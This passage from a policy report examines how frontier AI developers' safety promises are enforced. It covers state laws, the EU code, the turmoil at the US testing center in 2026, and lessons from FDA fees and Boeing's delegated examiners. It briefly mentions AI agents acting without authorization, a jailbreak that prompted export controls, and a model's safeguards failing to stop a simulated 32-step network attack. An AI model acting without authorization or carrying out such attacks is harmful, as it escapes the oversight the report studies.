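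Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Investors who bought shares after reading that would struggle to complain later that they hadn't expected this. The warning therefore gives executives more room to keep a promise, though it doesn't oblige them to.

Consumer-protection law has similar limits. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and states have their own laws. A developer that advertised a model as government-tested when no agency had seen it would clearly risk legal action. A broken promise to use 20% of compute for research would make a weaker case, because few customers choose a chatbot based on such a promise and the company could say it had intended to keep it.

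### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone further and passed laws specifically about frontier developers. The main duties in these laws apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
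| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Minimum size for a safety team | None | None | None |
| Minimum safety compute | None | None | None |
| Government testing | Not required | Not required | Not required |

None of these laws directly requires what companies promise under this kind of self-regulation, but they can make some of those promises binding indirectly by requiring companies to follow the rules they write for themselves.

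Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law's text, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and its "internal governance practices". If a company promised in its framework to give 5% of its compute to safety research but gave only 2%, California's attorney general could sue it.

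A cautious company lawyer would therefore advise leaving the 5% out. A company that has already included it can remove it, as long as the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. So the law lets a company drop a promise but makes it harder to do so in secret. In the two-company example, that would shorten the detection delay.

It is unclear whether California could enforce a promise that appears only in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, and not in the one the company wrote to comply with the law. But SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. This ban is useful for compute pledges because a company that claims to be keeping its promise when it isn't has made a false statement about the present, although a company that sincerely promises 20% of its compute and later changes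 its mind has not necessarily lied. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, so a vague pledge with several defensible readings would still be hard to challenge.

The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and much less for the largest. Running a test 30,000 times would cost about five times as much as that fine if each run cost the same as the UK institute's hardest hacking test. California's lawmakers originally planned a maximum of $10 million, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force a company to hand over internal documents, which it might fear more than the fine.

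SB 53 gives safety staff some protection too. If an employee who assesses or manages the most serious risks reports a substantial danger or a violation of the law, the developer may not punish them for it. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to deal with the problem, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees can sue over retaliation themselves and recover their legal fees. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

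New York's law borrows much of California's wording but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), these could include extra reporting requirements "to facilitate safety and transparency". The office could arguably use that power to make companies report how much compute their safety teams get, without a new law.

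Illinois also requires an audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says has no equivalent in the other two states. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must be competent in frontier safety and have no financial interest in the developer. The developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

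The auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass every year with a tiny safety team. If the framework included a number for staff or compute, someone independent would have to check whether the company met it.

SB 53 calls for a group of experts to design CalCompute, a state cloud cluster for research, if the legislature pays for it. The law sets aside none of that compute for testing frontier models.

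### The European code

The European Union combines voluntary and binding rules. Companies can choose whether to sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, but the AI Act applies to them either way. Following the code is one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

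The European code goes further than the state laws on resources. Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to giving the people who manage the most serious risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. The code sets no amounts, so companies and regulators can disagree about what is appropriate. It also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases, but they don't have to come from a government.

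Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

### The essays of November 30

Amodei wants American law to go much further. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024) reported that he called for mandatory testing at a safety summit in November 2024 because nothing ensured that companies followed their own plans. He said public attention and employees' concern had created some pressure but would not be enough in the end. By June 2026, he was arguing that it was time to regulate AI models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes.

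The essay of November 30, 2026 sets out five principles for a federal law:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models, and the companies can't refuse.
- Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators access close to that of an employee.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
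- The government can block a model that passes certain capability thresholds if safety and security have not improved to match.

The second principle would require companies to cooperate with government testers, which is now voluntary. None of the five principles sets a minimum for a safety team's size or its share of compute.

Altman and Brockman published their essay a few hours later. They want limits on how far AI can surpass people, with the limits rising as safety methods improve. They also want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argue that shared standards would keep cautious companies from losing out to reckless ones, and mention OpenAI's pause in September, which they say came "at a real competitive cost".

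That is the problem in the two-company example. A shared standard would solve part of it, because each company would know what the others had promised, but it would not reveal who was cheating. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay gives governments no specific role and doesn't explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

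OpenAI's proposed metric, perplexity, is also difficult to check. It measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between developers, and the company calculates its own figures on internal code. The essay neither repeats nor withdraws OpenAI's June call for compulsory testing.

Some critics think even Amodei's version is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports mandatory testing and embedded evaluators but would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. It estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period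 would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from a model of future progress and are very uncertain.

### Should promises come before laws?

The best argument for voluntary promises is speed. Amodei wants binding rules but thinks companies should set standards together in the meantime, because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028. The companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but says it leaves questions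 unanswered.

Opponents worry that promises also delay legislation. A legislator who would otherwise vote for compulsory testing can point to the companies' promises and decide to wait. If the companies then drop those promises, the public has also lost time in which a law could have passed. Congress has still not replaced the 2023 White House commitments with a law, which fits this worry, though it might not have passed one anyway.

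The states are a counterexample. California's lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice but that not all of them reported enough, so the law made publishing a framework compulsory. The voluntary promises gave lawmakers a basis for the law. They probably also made it milder, because a company loses little from a rule that requires what it already does. Anthropic supported all three state laws.

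Others object to binding rules themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam argues that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and then shut out newcomers.

This fear is reasonable for some of the proposals. Embedded evaluators and yearly audits cost a small company roughly as much as a large one, so they would burden a new competitor more. The existing state laws avoid most of this problem by applying their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, far more than a typical startup earns. The waiting period would help smaller rivals, because it would hold back whichever company had just built the most capable model. A law that required every developer to get a license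 before training a model would favor incumbents much more, and Le Pogam would have a stronger case against it.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes pages about keeping AI under control but none about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does ask for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgment calls while the science of measuring risk is so immature. He would still rather give the power to the government than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

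The courts offer another check on both companies and regulators. Amodei wants people harmed by AI to keep the right to sue a careless developer, even one that has followed every safety rule, and wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks lawsuits aren't enough on their own. A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst disasters.

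## How changes in government affect the arrangement

A company can keep a promise to help with government tests only if an agency is able to run them. In the United States, it became less certain in 2025 and 2026 that an agency could. The US center lost three directors in less than 18 months, and it had little say when the government restricted some of the most capable models. More developers agreed to let the center test their models over the same period, even though its position was getting weaker.

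### The change of mandate

The center's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office. According to Insurance Journal (2025), she had overseen the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements remained in place after she left. Later that month, Fortune (2025) reported on expected layoffs, which one advocate said would "severely impact" the government's ability to research AI risks.

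Lutnick gave the center its new name and mandate that June, and complained in the Commerce Department's announcement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new president had a different view of regulation, but the center's work changed less than the language used to describe it. It kept testing models for hacking, biological and chemical risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and published evaluations of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The center faced a more serious disruption in 2026.

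### Two directors in four months

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, headed the center for only four days. The White House was then in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk in March, after Anthropic refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic.

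An agency has good reason to be careful about letting people test their former employer's models. But Burns had moved across the country to take the job and had given up Anthropic shares, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, and any who consider a job at the center will know what happened to Burns.

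Chris Fall took over the center, announced the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and resigned on July 20. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head of the center. Raman had joined NIST only in June. The department gave no reason for Fall's departure and promised a new director within weeks, according to Quartz (2026). By November 8 the center still had no permanent director.

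### The halt to published assessments

In June 2026, White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out Trump's new executive order. Officials had also told the center to take down its announcement of the May agreements. Both claims come from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, whose report appears in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center continued to test models internally.

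OpenAI sided with the center: it had urged the administration to preserve the center's power, and it publicly called for the center to get more resources. This support suggests that at least one developer found the center useful. It doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted tougher tests, because a company might prefer a tester it already knows to security officials who could delay its next launch.

The halt was only partial. In July the center published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and then a joint report with the UK institute on Kimi K3, another Chinese model. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and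 its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Four closed models had already completed the attack, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of ten attempts. The written findings do not name any of the four.

Since then the center has published advice on methods. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents act without authorization. The tenth is to share information publicly. In November it released draft guidance on measuring uplift for public comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026).

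The center seems to have stopped publishing new findings about models, but the Associated Press overstated this in November when it reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. In late November, NIST's page about the center still listed the assessment of GLM-5.2 as the latest, and NIST's list of AI news in early December shows no newer one. The halt was reportedly because the administration was still carrying out the order, but officials finished the testing framework in August and no new assessments followed.

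Members of both parties objected. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible, because its findings help other researchers. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, complained that the center's latest evaluations reportedly left out censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. The administration's own AI plan had told the center to study these and to publish the results as appropriate.

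### Reporting to the White House

In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns was removed.

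The Associated Press then reported on November 8 that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), relied on two former officials who wanted to protect current staff from retaliation.

The table separates what is public from what rests on unnamed sources.

| Event in 2026 | On the record | From unnamed sources |
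|---|---|---|
| Burns leaves, April | Burns left within days, and Fall took over | White House officials forced Burns out, at least partly over ties to Anthropic |
| The page on the May agreements disappears | The page came down without explanation | White House officials told the center to remove it |
| Assessments stop, June | The center published two on Chinese models in July and none since | Cairncross and other officials ordered the halt |
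| Fall leaves, July | The Commerce Department confirmed a resignation and gave no reason | None of these reports explains it |
| Staff report to the White House, autumn | No public order | Officials planned to move three people, and asked staff to report informally |

The sources for the last row include current officials in the White House and the Commerce Department, so the plan was probably real. It is less certain how far the administration has carried it out. Khanna's letter treats Fall's departure as a second White House ouster, but the public evidence supports only a resignation.

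Critics told the Associated Press that White House control could lead officials to alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others argued that being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the center's experts can't influence a decision if the people making it never ask for their results, and a request for a larger budget is more likely to succeed with White House support. But no extra money had been reported by November, and influence that depends on a few officials can disappear quickly. Later that month the White House replaced Cairncross, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Because the arrangement was informal, the center's staff could not be sure that Cairncross's successor, Kirsten Davies, would want the same role.

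### The center and the UK institute

The UK institute has far more money than the US center, but sources differ on how much more. The Associated Press puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's, while Transformer says the institute has almost six times the center's funding. Most of the difference between these estimates comes from how they count the center's money. Roll Call reported that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, and the Associated Press uses that figure. Transformer counts $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which is spread over two years.

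The two ratios imply similar British budgets, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million. The six-to-one ratio better reflects what each agency could spend in 2026, but the loan will run out, so the eight-to-one ratio better reflects the funding the center can count on.

Transformer also reports that the institute has more than three times the center's staff. The difference shows in the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, which list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. That is some evidence that the institute had more effect on those models, though the center may have reported flaws that the companies kept secret or didn't credit. The center is able to find such flaws, as its work on ChatGPT Agent showed.

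The two agencies' publication practices have diverged. In December 2026 the institute published its Zero Energy results and named the OpenAI models it had tested. The center has published nothing comparable about an American model since the June halt.

The British institute is also close to its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. It has kept publishing, so a tester can advise political leaders and work with intelligence officials and still publish, as long as those leaders allow it. But the institute has no more legal protection than the center if a future prime minister wants to stop it from publishing, and the US government has already tried to delay its access to American models.

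### Did the center's tests change any decision?

The government's decisions about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 in June 2026 are the best test so far of whether the center's work affects outcomes. A letter of August 3 from five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) sets out the dates:

- **June 12:** The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.
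- **June 26:** The department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.
- **June 30:** The department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models.

The department used its power to require export licenses, which the U.S. House letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) called a significant new use of that authority. The department first cited an undisclosed national security concern, which was later described as a narrow jailbreak.

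The center belongs to the same department, and it seems to have tested the model only days before the order. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer reported that the evaluations had little influence and that the outcome depended on a contest among people close to the president. Fall was not among the seven officials Politico named as having weighed in at the start. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the order had taken effect. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access.

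The center could still have mattered in ways outsiders can't see. Its staff may have found the jailbreak or helped settle what Anthropic had to fix. Outsiders would need to see what the center reported and when the officials read it to know. The senators asked the administration for part of this information, including which agencies evaluate the risk and which officials decide.

On the public evidence, the center's tests have changed products but have not clearly changed a government decision. The center's staff showed OpenAI a flaw in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI wanted to fix and did. In June 2026, the government had the power to block a model, and one of its agencies had relevant test results, but no rule connected the results to the use of that power. Such a rule would also help companies, because a developer could find out which result would lead to a restriction and what it would have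 to change to get the restriction lifted.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could give the center a basis in law, more money or a stronger role in testing. Three proposals would each affect it differently.

| Proposal | Effect on the center | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts it in law, authorizes $20 million a year for 2027–2032, and orders a study of moving it out of NIST | The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026 |
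| Great American AI Act | Authorizes $100 million, moves it out of NIST but keeps it in the Commerce Department, and has it license outside auditors | Still a discussion draft in July 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department writes the rules for compulsory tests, but the NSA does the reviews | Referred to two House committees after its introduction in November 2026 |

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the first bill and co-wrote the second, called $20 million "insufficient" in committee. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Transformer reports that House budget rules capped the amount at $20 million.

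Even a higher authorization would only set a ceiling on funding, because the money comes from a separate appropriation. Congress could authorize $100 million for the center and keep giving it $10 million.

A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the center or rewrite its mandate. By itself, it would not stop a president from removing a director after four days or an official from blocking a report. To prevent those things, the law would have to give the director a fixed term, require the center to publish its findings unless they meet a narrow test for secrecy, and fund it for several years at a time. It would also have to say what happens after a bad test result, or officials could ignore the center even if it were secure and well funded.

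The center is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and that goal can conflict with finding faults in a leading American product. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, which has national security expertise and computing agreements with AI companies, or to the State or War departments. A security department might protect the center's secrets better, but it would probably publish less.

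According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), Obernolte hoped that a bill from the summer would pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. The bill would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Any bill that has not passed by January 3 lapses, and a member has to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, may go ahead with a revised version without his support. The five senators who called for a statutory framework in August are all Democrats, so their proposal has a better chance of a vote next year. Trump could still veto it.

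### When an agency loses capacity

A testing agreement can stop working if the agency loses staff, even if the agency stays open. Suppose a thorough test takes four people 30 days, and an agency has 12 people who can do it. It can test three models at a time. If six of those people leave, it can thoroughly test only one. Three companies may still deliver their models on time and truthfully say that they gave the government access, but at least one of the models will get a superficial test or none, and the public would not know which.

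The loss of government testers also affects the companies' liaison staff. OpenAI's weekly meetings with the UK institute in 2025 would have been pointless without enough people on the government side to use what OpenAI supplied. If the testers leave, a company will probably move its liaison staff to other work, perhaps with private evaluators. Hiring new testers isn't enough to get the liaison staff back, because the testers have to learn how the company's systems work and the company has to decide how far to trust them.

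Compute is easier to redirect, because a company that has reserved chips for government tests can use them for training or customers the same day. Credits may also expire before a short-staffed agency can use them, which saves the company money when the government cuts the agency's staff. The company could prevent this by letting unused credits carry over or by allowing the agency to transfer them to another public tester.

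Shared models need more care because a tester's account may give access to an unreleased model with its refusals removed, and leaving that account open after the tester has left would be dangerous. The agency also holds records of flaws that the company may not have fixed. An agency that has lost many of its testers should close their accounts at once and hand their unfinished findings to someone who can test the company's fixes.

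Private evaluators can take over some of the work, and the UK institute can take over more, but neither can fully replace an American agency. MeriTalk reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the bill for compulsory NSA reviews, argues that outside organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The clearances matter most for tests involving biological and chemical weapons. If the center can't run those tests, a company can't compensate by offering more chips or earlier access.

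## What happened when other industries paid for or housed their examiners

An agency without enough examiners can get help from the industry it examines. In the United States, drug companies have paid for their regulator's staff for decades, aircraft manufacturers have lent their regulator their own employees, and nuclear operators have run a joint inspectorate. These industries provide much more evidence about how such arrangements hold up than AI does so far.

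| | Who pays | Who employs the examiner | Who can check the result | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug review | Drug companies pay about three-quarters, taxpayers the rest | The Food and Drug Administration | Outside scientists, Congress and the courts | The agency refuses or withdraws approval |
| Aircraft certification | The manufacturer pays its own examiners, and taxpayers pay the officials who oversee them | Mostly the manufacturer | The Federal Aviation Administration and foreign regulators | Regulators can ground the aircraft |
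| Nuclear peer inspection | Nuclear operators | An industry institute, with help from other operators' staff | Other operators and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Peer pressure and dearer insurance, and the commission can close the plant |
| Voluntary government tests of AI | Mostly taxpayers | A government agency | Usually nobody, unless the agency or the developer publishes | The developer usually decides |

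### The fees drug companies pay

A company can't sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 1992, Congress let the agency charge drug companies part of the cost of its reviews, and the agency promised faster decisions in return. The fees covered 7% of the cost in fiscal 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By fiscal 2025 they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

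A drug company pays the FDA when it submits an application, whether or not the drug is approved. The full fee was about $4.3 million in fiscal 2025. Application fees are meant to bring in only a fifth of the fee income, and the rest comes from a yearly charge of about $400,000 on each eligible drug already on the market. The FDA pools the fees and spends them on reviews in general, so no company pays for its own reviewers. If one company withdrew an application in protest, the agency would lose about 0.3% of its fee income.

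The yearly charge gives the agency little financial reason to approve more drugs. A formula in the law sets the total that the agency aims to collect, and the agency divides most of that total among the drugs on the market, so another approval mainly lowers the charge for each drug.

Congress also attached three conditions, which the agency must meet every year before it can use the fees:

- Its total public funding for salaries and expenses must be at least the 1997 amount, adjusted for inflation.
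- Congress must specify the fee amount in that year's spending law.
- The agency must spend at least as much public money on drug reviews as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation.

The last condition set a floor of $287.6 million on public spending in fiscal 2025, and the agency spent $399.0 million. The floor keeps Congress from making the industry pay the full cost, but the public share has still shrunk because the floor rises with inflation and not with the amount of work. Congress could have let the public share fall to about 16% that year without breaking the rule.

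The industry's influence comes mostly from having to renew the fees. Every five years, the agency and the industry negotiate performance goals, such as how quickly the agency should finish a review. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has generally accepted the results unchanged. The current authority to collect fees expires on September 30, 2027. If Congress has not renewed it by then, the agency would lose a substantial share of its funding for drug reviews, according to the industry association BIO (2026). At the end of fiscal 2025, the agency had about 11.5 weeks of operating money in reserve.

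That gives the agency a reason to keep the industry reasonably happy. But companies also depend on the agency, because they can't sell new drugs if there is nobody to review them.

### Did faster reviews make drugs less safe?

The median time to approve a new drug fell from about two years in the early 1990s to about one year by the end of the decade. The agency now aims to decide most standard applications within ten months and most priority ones within six. For entirely new drugs, it counts those months from the end of a 60-day filing period.

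In its *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports*, the FDA credits drug company fees with speeding up reviews. But having extra reviewers mattered more than who paid for them. Carpenter and colleagues (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, found that reviews sped up as staff numbers grew, whatever the source of the money. Congress could probably have achieved the same speed with taxpayer money, if it had been willing to spend it.

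Critics have long argued that faster drug approval came at the expense of safety, and pointed to drugs that companies recalled soon after approval (Vogt and Randall, 2002, *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*). Early recalls are weak evidence on their own. Faster approval also meant that more drugs reached American patients first, so side effects that might once have emerged in other countries emerged in the United States.

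*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) used a better test, comparing drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before the deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the danger came from the deadline, and a publicly funded agency with the same deadline might have made the same mistakes.

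Slow reviews also harm people who need the drug. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that quicker access under the fee program had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Both studies could be right, since rushed decisions can cause some harm even if faster reviews do more good overall. By 2008 the general view was that the program had succeeded, but questions about conflicts of interest returned at every renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008).

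Researchers could do these studies because approval dates and withdrawals are public. The FDA also posts its reviewers' written assessments of drugs it approves. Nobody could do a similar study of the US government's AI reviews while they stay secret.

### Boeing's examiners

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Much of the work is checking engineering data and tests against detailed regulations, and manufacturers' own employees do a lot of this checking. Federal officials were already using private individuals for such checks in the 1920s (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The FAA argues that delegating routine tasks lets its own specialists concentrate on new technology and safety-critical systems.

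The FAA used to appoint these examiners individually and give each of them a contact at the agency. Under a program it created in 2005, it authorizes whole companies instead, and experienced companies can choose their own examiners. Boeing eventually appointed and managed about 1,500 of them. They were supposed to act for the FAA and independently of Boeing, but Boeing paid their salaries and supervised them.

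The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees. Of these, 24 were engineers, roughly one for every 62 of Boeing's representatives, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both the old and new systems told The Seattle Times that examiners under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check had disappeared.

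The FAA also delegated more of the work as the 737 MAX neared approval. In 2013, it gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%). By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87%).

### What the 737 MAX investigations found

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor sent false readings to MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to bring it up. Boeing had let MCAS act on a single sensor's reading, and most pilots didn't know the software existed.

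Some of Boeing's representatives had known about parts of the problem. In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside the company about what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received bad sensor data. Boeing dismissed some of the concerns and did not thoroughly investigate others. The representative did not pass them on to the FAA, and no rule required it.

In 2013, another representative had gone along with Boeing's plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. This second case is more worrying for anyone designing a safety team, because the examiner needed a reason to disagree with the company more than protection from it.

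Boeing also ran a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing didn't share the result with the FAA and had no duty to do so.

In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures are high for people whose job was to judge their employer's product on the government's behalf, though the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure does not estimate how often such pressure changed a decision.

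The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) reached a similar conclusion in February 2021 without relying on the House Democrats' account. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that this process did not make Boeing's examiners independent enough. The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

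Boeing's employment of the examiners was only one of several problems. Its engineers had made bad assumptions about how pilots would react, and the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old designs. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Those specialists already worked for the government, so moving every examiner onto its payroll would not have prevented this.

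### The 2020 reform

Boeing still employs and pays its examiners, but a law Congress passed in December 2020 addresses several of the weaknesses that investigators found.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Boeing chose its examiners with little FAA involvement | The FAA reviews each new nominee within 30 days and can reject anyone |
| Examiners reached the FAA mainly through Boeing's managers and advisers | The FAA assigns its own advisers, and neither side may stop examiners from talking to them |
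| Examiners felt pressure from the company | Supervisors at airliner manufacturers may not interfere with examiners' work |
| Boeing could keep some alarming information to itself | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical design information, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| An earlier law pushed the FAA to delegate | Congress struck out a duty to "delegate fully" |

The last change appears in the amendment notes to *49 U.S.C. Chapter 447*. Supervisors who put undue pressure on examiners can also face civil penalties, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes a 2022 policy that requires companies to investigate every allegation of interference and report the results to the agency. An expert panel later made 53 recommendations about Boeing's safety culture, 44 of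 them to Boeing, and the FAA agreed with all of them.

On paper, these rules are a large improvement. It's harder to tell how well they work, because serious certification failures are rare and new airliners take years to develop. The law requires the FAA to audit each company's examiners at least once every seven years. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012 and received approval in 2017, so an aircraft could go through the whole certification process between two such audits. The FAA must also carry out regular inspections, however. DOT OIG lists two of its 14 recommendations as still open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing designs.

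The heaviest penalties came from outside the delegation system. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, and the plane stayed grounded for 20 months. Boeing also agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal penalties and compensation, according to DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021). By contrast, the FAA had collected an initial $12 million in a settlement over earlier safety violations, an amount a company might reasonably have treated as a cost of doing business.

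### How nuclear operators inspect one another

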